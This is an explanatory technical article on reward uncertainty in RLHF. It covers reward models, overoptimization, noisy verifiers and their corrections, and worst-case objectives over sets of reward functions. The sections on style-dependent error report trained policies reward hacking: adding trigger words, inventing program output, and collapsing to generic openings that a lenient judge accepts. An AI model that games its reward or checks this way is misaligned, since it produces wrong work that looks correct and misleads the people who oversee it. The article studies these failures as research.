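# Uncertainty sets and robustness to reward noise in reinforcement learning for language models

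## How a reward model is used in training, and what an uncertainty set adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons, then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. The method suits qualities such as tact or clarity, which readers easily recognise but find hard to write down as a rule.

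The reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want. The comparisons are limited in number, the people who make them often disagree, and training can move the language model towards answers unlike any in the comparison data. To allow for this, a developer can replace the single reward function with an uncertainty set, which is a collection of reward functions that the evidence does not rule out. The developer then trains the language model to do as well as possible under the least favourable function in the set. The technique comes from operations research and is decades older than language models.

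RLHF is now one stage of a longer process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) divides training after pretraining into instruction fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. RLHF is the main method for preference fine-tuning, where a program usually can't check the answer and the reward has to come from a model.

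### Fitting the reward model

Training starts from a language model already fine-tuned on good example answers. This model is the reference policy, π_ref, a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The policy being trained, π, starts as a copy of π_ref. The reference policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. According to Lambert, the comparisons for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method others followed, covered about 33,000 prompts.

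To turn choices into scores, developers assume that every response has an underlying reward r(x,y), the true reward, which nobody observes. They also assume that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one response's reward is one point higher, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is three points higher, the chance is 95%.

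The reward model is usually a language model with one extra linear layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over all comparisons, where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l is the one the labeller rejected. The fitted score is the proxy reward, which is used in place of the true reward from this point on.

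### The training objective and its solution

The developer now looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts from a training set and responses from the policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when π and π_ref are the same and positive otherwise, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

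This problem has an exact solution with a short derivation. Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimising the policy's average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β. Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses. For each prompt, the quantity to minimise then equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), less log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

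π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy takes the reference policy and scales each response's probability up or down exponentially with its reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by one point, the optimal policy favours the higher-reward response by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. Errors in the reward have the same exponential effect. If the reward model overrates a response by half a point, the odds in favour of that response rise by a factor of about 1.6 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 0.1.

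The sum in Z(x) runs over every text the model could produce, so developers approximate the optimum. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, scores them and changes the policy in many small steps, raising the probability of responses that score higher than a separate value network predicted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a value network. Instead, it samples several responses to one prompt and normalises each score against the rest of the group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as the dominant choice for training reasoning models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the closed-form solution so that the reward becomes β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus β·log Z(x). The Z(x) terms cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons,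 without a separate reward model. Best-of-n selection involves no training. The policy produces n responses and the user receives the one with the highest proxy reward.

### The free constant at each prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to one prompt, and three points for another prompt, therefore changes none of the predicted choices. Even with more comparisons of this kind, the data determine r(x,y) only up to a term f(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ by such a term also lead to the same optimal policy. The factor exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both the weight of every response and the normaliser Z(x), so it cancels.

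The constant does no harm when there is only one reward function, but it can decide the outcome when there are several. Suppose reward model 1 scores responses A and B as 1 and 0, while reward model 2 scores them as 0 and 1. A cautious developer gives each response the lower of its two scores. The table shows the result for three versions of model 2 that fit the comparison data equally well.

| Constant added to model 2 | Lower score for A | Lower score for B | Response with the higher result |
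|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| +10 | 1 | 0 | A |
| −10 | −10 | −9 | B |

Any method that takes a minimum over reward functions therefore needs a rule for lining up their levels, which the comparisons do not provide. One such rule is to subtract from each reward model's scores the average score it gives to the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. GRPO's group normalisation does not solve the problem if it is applied to the combined score, after the minimum is taken.

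### Overoptimization

Early in training, the proxy reward and the true reward tend to rise together. Later, the proxy reward often keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a specific flaw in the proxy. Answer length is a familiar example. If the longer answers in the comparison data were usually better, the reward model may give higher scores for length itself, and the policy then produces long answers where short ones would do.

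Measuring the effect requires the true reward at many points during training, and human labels on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies, by PPO and by best-of-n selection, and tracked the gold score throughout.

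The gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for coefficients fitted to the data. The gold score followed

- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n selection
- d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient a determines the early gain, and b determines the loss that eventually overtakes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and its predictions agreed with the data when they later tested it at n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

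Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b. More comparison data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which its gold score peaked.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given distance from the starting policy, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. Its effect on the gold score was similar to that of stopping training early. The researchers caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty on distance limits the damage from a wrong reward but does not change the direction in which that reward moves the policy, so any correction has to come from the reward signal itself.

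The gold model is also a stand-in for human labellers. Its labels contained no noise, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers mark and what people want. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) added label noise in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They rebuilt the set-up with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion, and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons in one version of the data, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. Single reward models still overoptimized. Random noise is a different problem from systematic error in the reward function and has different remedies. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the study to DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

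### Robust optimization

Robust optimization is a way of planning around an estimate that may be wrong. The planner starts with a nominal value, the best single estimate of an unknown quantity, and defines an uncertainty set around it containing the values that remain possible. The planner then evaluates each plan under the worst value in the set and picks the plan with the highest worst-case result. This is called a max-min problem. The chosen plan is guaranteed to do at least as well as its worst-case result only if the true value lies in the set.

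Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, trace the approach to Soyster's 1973 work on linear programs with uncertain constraints, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski extended in 1999. Researchers then applied it to Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential decisions. Such a process has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action leads from one state to another. Most of the robust work concerned the transitions. An early example is Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003). In 2021, Derman, Geist and Mannor's *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* still introduced robust Markov decision processes as a way to handle "changing or partially known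 system dynamics".

Xu and Mannor studied planning when the transitions are known but the rewards are not. They objected that pure worst-case planning can produce a plan that is mediocre under every possible reward, that the plan's quality depends on the exact shape of an uncertainty set often chosen ad hoc, and that the nominal reward gets no special weight even though it may be close to the truth. They proposed maximising λ times the nominal value plus (1 − λ) times the worst-case value, with λ between 0 and 1. Assuming that reward errors in different states are independent, they gave an algorithm that finds the best plan for every λ in one pass, so the planner can see the whole trade-off before choosing.

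Xu and Mannor's example is a machine that wears out. At each stage the operator either replaces it at a known price or runs it for another period at a cost known only to within an interval, which widens with wear. Planning on the nominal costs alone gave a total cost of 16.79 in the nominal case and 29.28 in the worst case. Planning only for the worst case gave 18.76 and 25.68, which raised the nominal total by about 12% and lowered the worst-case total by about 12%. When Xu and Mannor drew running costs at random from the intervals, the plans near the nominal end did best on average but worse on measures that penalize large deviations.

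The problem is much harder when the transitions are uncertain. For the same weighted objective, the paper gives a small example in which the best action depends on how the process reached its current state, which makes the problem intractable in general. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) later replaced the single uncertainty set with a nested series of sets, each tied to a level of confidence.

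### Why the reward is the uncertain part for a language model

Text generation fits the same framework. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far (a token is a word or a piece of one), the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. *From r to Q* (2024) sets the problem out this way, with deterministic transitions. Appending a token requires no estimate of the transition, whereas a robot designer has to estimate how far a wheel slips on a wet floor. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) adds that the reward arrives only with the token that ends the response. Lambert simplifies further by treating the whole response as one action, after which the episode ends.

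The remaining source of uncertainty is the reward, which developers have to infer from comparisons. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They argue that the reward is the random variable that matters in RLHF because an autoregressive policy, which writes token by token, has deterministic transitions. This argument applies to a single response to a fixed prompt. When a model calls outside tools or holds a conversation, transitions are uncertain again because the next state also depends on what the tool or the other speaker returns.

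In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) attribute the earlier neglect of reward uncertainty to the field's focus on applications such as robotics. They apply Xu and Mannor's weighted objective to RLHF almost unchanged. Their version uses a nominal reward model and a finite set of alternative reward functions around it, and a weight λ balances the nominal value against the worst-case value.

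## Telling random reward noise from systematic reward error

Yan and colleagues' method protects a policy only if its set of alternative reward functions includes the true reward. That depends on how the proxy reward is wrong, so a developer needs to identify the kind of error before building the set. For some errors, a set doesn't help and a simple correction works better.

### Three kinds of reward error

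Reward noise is random error that, given a response's true quality, doesn't depend on its content. For example, a labeller clicks the wrong button, or a test server times out and records a failure. If such errors reverse a quarter of all comparisons, the rate Coste and colleagues used in their experiment, a response that is three points better than its rival wins 73% of comparisons instead of 95%. A reward model fitted to that pair estimates the gap at about one point, which is too small but still ranks the better response first.

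Estimation error comes from too few comparisons. If labellers prefer response A to response B in 6 of 10 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in reward runs from about −1.0 to 2.0, so B may well be better. If they prefer A in 600 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 0.3 and 0.5.

More data does not remove systematic error, or reward misspecification. Suppose B is the better response but labellers lean towards A because it is longer. A's true reward minus B's is negative, but a thousand comparisons still give an interval of 0.3 to 0.5 for this difference, which excludes the true value. Every reward model fitted to these comparisons tends to overrate length, so an ensemble of them has the same fault.

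Uncertainty sets are naturally suited to estimation error. A set containing only reward functions that fit the data will miss systematic error, because the true reward fits the biased data poorly and is left out. To cover this error, the developer has to add functions that fit the data badly, such as ones that subtract points for length, which requires some outside knowledge of the bias's direction. Random noise varies from one occasion to the next, so no fixed reward function describes it, but its average effect is predictable, and a developer who knows the error rates can correct for it. Noise also makes each comparison less informative, which increases estimation error and calls for a wider set.

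A developer can detect random labelling slips by asking for a second label on the same pair, and estimation error by refitting the reward model on another sample of comparisons. Neither check detects an error that all the labellers share. To find shared errors, the developer needs an independent standard, or a test that changes a response's style while keeping its quality fixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. In one study, researchers trained a policy against a model that scores individual reasoning steps, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the policy's responses.

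### Random noise in a pass-or-fail reward

Most of the evidence on reward noise comes from verifiable rewards, where researchers can often determine the true reward. A verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Let r be the true reward, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The false-positive rate ρ₀ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong response, and the false-negative rate ρ₁ is the probability that it rejects a correct one.

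A correct response earns an average observed reward of 1 − ρ₁, and a wrong one earns ρ₀. One formula covers both cases:

E[observed reward | r] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · r

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The slope is 0.7, so the average gap between their rewards is 70% of its true size. The constant 0.1 applies equally to every response, so it doesn't change which policy is best. As long as the slope is positive, a policy that maximises the observed reward also maximises the true reward.

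The KL penalty complicates this slightly, because the factor by which the optimal policy favours a correct response falls from exp(1/β) to exp(0.7/β), or from about 22,000 to 1,100 at β = 0.1. The policy therefore stays closer to the reference policy than the designers intended, even with unlimited training. Multiplying β by 0.7 restores the original factor.

Solving the formula for r gives a corrected reward, (observed reward − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). In the example, an accepted response earns 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. A correct response averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, matching their true rewards. The correction also widens the gap between the two possible rewards from 1 to 1.43. If the error rates added up to 0.9, the gap would be 10, and the developer would need many more samples to detect the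 same difference between correct and wrong responses.

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad and colleagues studied the slope, which they call J. Their analysis predicts that learning slows in proportion as J falls, stops at J = 0 and reverses below zero. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and flipping unit test results at random, with no KL penalty and five runs per setting. According to Gupta and Joshi, the results followed the prediction with one exception. At J = 0.3, models solved 16.0% of problems on the first attempt when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with a perfect verifier. Within a fixed amount of training, J alone therefore does not determine how much noise reduces accuracy.

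### When the error depends on style

The derivation assumes that ρ₀ is the same for every wrong response. Suppose instead that the verifier is a language model that is easily impressed by a confident opening. It accepts 10% of wrong answers in a plain style and 90% of wrong answers in a persuasive one, and it still rejects 20% of correct answers in either style. The average observed rewards are:

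| | Plain style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A persuasive wrong answer now gets a higher reward than any correct answer. Among persuasive answers, the slope is 1 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.1, so getting more answers right lowers the reward. An audit before training could easily miss this, because if only 1% of the model's wrong answers are persuasive at the start, the average false-positive rate is 10.8%, barely above the 10% for plain answers.

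Systematic error can do a lot of damage even when correct answers still earn more than wrong ones. If the verifier accepts 70% of persuasive wrong answers, correct answers in the same style earn only 0.1 more on average. Once the policy has adopted that style, it gains little reward by improving its answers.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built errors into the verifier used to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. The task was adding several decimal numbers, for which a program can compute the true reward. Random flips delayed learning but had little effect on the final score in most runs. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

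The model learned to put the trigger "Certainly" in front of mostly sound arithmetic, but with "python" it wrote out a program and then invented the program's output. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss tracked the extra reward for responses with the trigger, multiplied by how often the trigger appeared at the start. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and learning stalled. Under random noise the false-positive rate stays constant, so a rising rate is a sign of systematic error. False negatives tied to a format did less harm because the policy could learn to avoid the format. For example, the policy answered in Chinese when the verifier rejected correct answers in English.

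The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody has tampered with. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run in which a language-model judge was susceptible to generic openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

### Correcting the reward when the rates are known

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) proposed two corrections. The backward correction is the formula above and needs both error rates. The forward correction needs only ρ₁. It leaves the reward unchanged and sets each response's weight in the policy update to ρ₁ if the response was accepted and ρ₁ − 1 if it was rejected.

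With ρ₁ = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong response, with ρ₀ = 0.1, has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, the update pushes down only wrong responses, and correct responses become more likely because probabilities must add up to one. The expected update is 0.7 times the one that a perfect verifier would give.

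Standard GRPO cancels both corrections. Suppose a group of four responses receives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. Doing the same to the backward-corrected rewards of 1.286, 1.286, −0.143 and −0.143 gives the same result. Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide by the group's standard deviation, and in the forward version they don't subtract the group mean either.

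It is unclear where the benefit comes from. Under constant error rates, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, and the forward weight is the observed reward minus 0.8. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant does not change the expected update, but suggest it matters in finite batches with clipping, which limits how far one step can change the policy. Their corrected runs also normalise rewards differently from the uncorrected GRPO run, and the main comparisons do not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the correction.

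Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. They tested the models on six sets of problems and averaged the share solved on a single attempt. With synthetic noise at ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, both corrections improved on uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. The backward correction did worse when the researchers deliberately gave it error rates that were too high, because this shrank its denominator. The forward correction was much less sensitive to mistakes in ρ₁.

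They then varied the error rates, setting the false-negative rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false-positive rate of 20% throughout. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. The drop after uncorrected training is surprising, because even in the worst format the slope was 1 − 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.35, for which the simple theory predicts slow improvement.

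For real verifier errors, Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker and estimated ρ₁ during training. They sent a random 10% of the checker's rejections to a small language model for a second opinion, which they call an appeal. If the checker accepts 100 responses and the appeals overturn 2 rejections, about 20 correct responses were probably rejected in all, and the estimate of ρ₁ is 20/120, or 17%. Average scores on the six test sets were:

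| Model | Before training | Language-model judge | Rule-based checker | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 29.6 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the plain rule-based checker. On a second measure, whether at least one of eight attempts succeeds, it scored slightly lower than the checker for two of the four models. The judge's poor results are consistent with the same paper's audit of 500 responses, in which the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while the judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

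Both corrections assume that the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the response is correct. If a phrase makes the verifier more lenient, the verifier's errors covary with the policy's choice of words, and Cai and colleagues show that a bias equal to that covariance remains after correction. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against a false positive that the policy could learn to trigger. They also cite an experiment by Zhu and Kang that used the model's own mistakes as reference answers. The forward correction failed in that experiment even with the true error rates.

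### How much noise training tolerates

Some of the results that Gupta and Joshi collected suggest that training can tolerate a lot of reward noise. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though the slope was still 0.4.

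How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they inverted all the test results for a group of responses with probability p. An inversion reverses the comparison between the responses, so the average comparison is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the clean one, or 60% of it at p = 0.2.

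The average validation score stayed within one point of the clean score of 0.890 up to p = 0.2 and was two points lower at p = 0.3. The 95% interval at p = 0.2 runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the uncertainty is larger than these differences. Flipping 10% of individual responses or individual tests, which changes the order of responses within a group, lowered scores more. The best scores were 0.864 and 0.854, respectively, compared with 0.900 for clean training. However, most noise types had only one or two runs, and a fixed penalty for badly formatted code gave every model some clean signal at any noise level.

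When a language-model judge replaced the unit tests, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The policy trained with the smaller judge peaked early and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising, which is the pattern of overoptimization. Plesner and colleagues did one run with each judge and do not claim to know which of the smaller judge's errors caused the decline.

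Other researchers report much larger losses. El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without clipping, and restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. Zhu and Kang, whose wrong labels came from the model's own errors, measured losses of 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8 points at 100%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that separating random flips from errors that depend on the content of the response resolves most of the conflict. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but it does not establish a safe noise level, because the losses from purely random noise also vary widely with the model and the training settings.

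### Whether errors in a group are independent

Averaging over a GRPO group should reduce the effect of any single verifier error, but it works well only if the errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, based on 24,998 groups of eight Qwen2.5-1.5B answers to mathematics problems. With this correlation, the usual formula from survey sampling gives an effective number of independent errors per group of 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7.

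The correlation was close to zero for answers with units attached and 0.69 for answers with square roots, so part of it may come from notation that the checker handles badly. Prompt difficulty may also contribute, because hard prompts can produce more errors than easy ones, which creates a correlation even if the errors are independent for any given prompt. Xin does not separate the two explanations.

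Correlated errors can remove the learning signal without misleading the policy. If the checker rejects all the correct answers in a group, every response earns zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. This loss can be permanent, and a larger group would not help, because a rule-based checker rejects the same notation every time. Plesner and colleagues instead drew new errors whenever a prompt came up again.

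### Gains from spurious rewards

If the reward is purely random, the slope is zero and the policy should learn nothing. But when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

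Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for the gains. Clipping may amplify a behavior the model already has, such as reasoning in code. The model may have been trained on the test problems, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. The gains may also depend on how strong the model already is, as some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

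Whichever is right, a high score after training on noisy rewards is weak evidence that a method is robust, because the model might have reached much the same score with no information in the reward. A noise experiment therefore needs a baseline run with random rewards, at least one model from another family, and test problems written after the model's training data were collected. This objection applies to most of the studies in the review that train a policy, since 44 of those 46 use a Qwen model. It applies to Cai and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math, and is also relevant to Yan and colleagues' experiment, discussed later, with random rewards and a minimum over several reward heads.

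### When to correct and when to use a set

Correction is the better choice when the noise rate is known and roughly the same for every style and format of answer. The developer should measure the rate on the current policy's responses, and measure it again as training continues. The false positive and false negative rates should also sum to well under one, or the corrected rewards become too erratic to use.

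Under these conditions, a worst-case set would not improve the ranking of responses even if the rates were only roughly known. Suppose ρ₀ lies between 0 and 0.2 and ρ₁ between 0.1 and 0.3. A response with average observed reward m has an implied true reward of (m − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), which rises with m for every pair of rates in the range. The lowest implied reward therefore also rises with m, and ranking responses by it gives the same order as ranking them by the uncorrected reward. The set can only change the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, which the developer can adjust directly through β.

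Style-dependent errors call for a different choice. Suppose the false-negative rate is ρ₁ = 0.2, and a policy that writes plainly has 66% of its answers accepted while one that writes persuasively has 80% accepted. If the false-positive rate is 10% for both, the correction gives true scores of 80% and 100% and favours the persuasive policy. If the developer knows only that the false-positive rate for persuasive answers is between 10% and 80%, all of that policy's answers could be wrong. A worst-case comparison then favours the plain policy, but only because the developer suspected the persuasive style and included the higher rates in the uncertainty set.

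RLHF rarely meets the conditions for correcting reward noise. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates for reward models from a sample of mathematics answers with known labels, and gained up to 6.7 points by correcting for them. But qualities such as tact or clarity have no answer key from which to measure an error rate.

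## Writing the worst-case objective

Without an answer key, several reward functions may fit the comparisons about equally well. Training needs a single objective, so the developer has to decide how to combine the functions' scores. We assume for now that the uncertainty set has already been chosen and contains the true reward.

### Where to take the minimum

Call the set R, and imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks rewards from R to make its value as low as possible. Under a function-level minimum, the adversary must pick one reward function and apply it to every prompt and response. The policy's value is then

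min over r in R of E[r(x,y)]

Under a per-response minimum, the adversary may pick a different function for each response, and the value is

E[min over r in R of r(x,y)]

In both cases the developer subtracts β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) and looks for the policy that maximizes the result. Both worst-case values are lower bounds on the policy's true average reward. The per-response value is never higher than the other, because an adversary who can switch reward functions between responses can also use the same one for all of them.

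The difference can change which response the policy learns to give. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is brief, B is detailed, and C is a vague answer of medium length. The data do not settle whether readers prefer A or B, so the set contains two functions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| r₂ | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Per-response minimum | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Without a KL penalty, maximising the per-response minimum gives a policy that always chooses C. Maximising the function-level minimum gives one that chooses A and B equally often, which averages 2 under either function. The average of r₁ and r₂ is 2 for A and B and 1.5 for C, so no policy can average more than 2 under both functions.

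We now add a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third. The closed-form solution for the per-response minimum multiplies these probabilities by exp(1), exp(1) and exp(1.5) and normalizes the results, which gives a policy of about (0.27, 0.27, 0.45).

The function-level problem takes one more step, which is to swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. The minimax theorem allows this for a finite set of functions, as long as the adversary may also choose a weighted average of them. The best policy is then the ordinary closed-form solution for the weighted average whose best achievable value is lowest. Here the weights are equal by symmetry, so the averaged reward is (2, 2, 1.5) and the policy is about (0.38, 0.38, 0.23).

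The reference policy averages 1.83 under either function. The function-level policy raises this to 1.88, but the per-response policy lowers it to 1.77. Training on the per-response minimum has therefore made the policy worse than the reference under both functions the developer considers possible. This happens because A's low score comes from r₂ and B's from r₁, and no function in the set gives both a score of 1.

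If the set also contained the function (1, 1, 1.5), the two minima would agree. In research on robust decision processes, a set is called rectangular if the error in each state can vary independently of the others. Xu and Mannor made this assumption about their machine's running costs. It is harder to defend for a reward model, because a tendency to overrate length affects many responses at once. For one method based on confidence bounds, discussed later, there is a proof that taking the minimum over whole functions is less pessimistic than taking it separately for each response.

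The function-level minimum, however, protects only the average reward. If r₁ is the true reward, half the users who ask the question get response B, worth 1, while a policy that always answers C gives everyone 1.5. Over many prompts, good answers about cooking can make up for bad ones about medicine. A developer who worries about individual bad answers may accept the extra caution of the per-response minimum, or compromise by letting the adversary pick one reward function per prompt.

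The per-response minimum is also easier to compute. The developer scores each sampled response with every reward function, keeps the lowest score and runs PPO as usual. For the function-level minimum, the developer must estimate the policy's average reward under each function and train on the function with the lowest average, which may change during training. For example, a policy trained on r₂ shifts towards B until r₁ gives the lower average.

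*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) tests fictitious play, a standard method for such games, on ten problems with five options each. The method alternates between finding the best policy against the average of past rewards and finding the worst reward function against the average of past policies. It failed when given only a noisy reward for the option it had chosen, but a version given the rewards of all five options did well. RLHF falls between these two cases, since every reward model can score a sampled response but nobody scores the responses that the policy did not sample.

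Papers are not always clear about which minimum they use. Yan and colleagues put the minimum outside the average in their formula, which makes the objective function-level, but when they explain why the method works, they describe taking the lowest reward for each response.

### Lining up the reward functions

Both minima depend on the constant that the comparisons leave undetermined at each prompt. For example, adding 2 to every score in r₂ gives (3, 5, 3.5). The per-response minimum is then (3, 1, 1.5), which equals r₁. The function-level minimum also reduces to r₁, because no policy has a lower average under the shifted r₂ than under r₁. The shifted r₂ therefore has no effect on training with either minimum. With β = 1, the trained policy chooses A 74% of the time and averages 1.28 under the original r₂, compared with 1.83 for the reference policy.

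Subtracting each function's average score for the reference policy's responses, as suggested earlier, removes the constant. In the example, the average under r₂ is 1.83 before the addition and 3.83 after it, and the centred scores are the same in both cases:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁, centred | 1.17 | −0.83 | −0.33 |
| r₂, centred | −0.83 | 1.17 | −0.33 |

A score of zero now means "as good as the reference policy's average response", so the objective measures the worst-case improvement over the reference policy. The reference policy itself scores zero under every function in the set, so the policy that maximizes the function-level minimum cannot score below it under any of them. The per-response minimum lacks this guarantee, as the drop from 1.83 to 1.77 showed.

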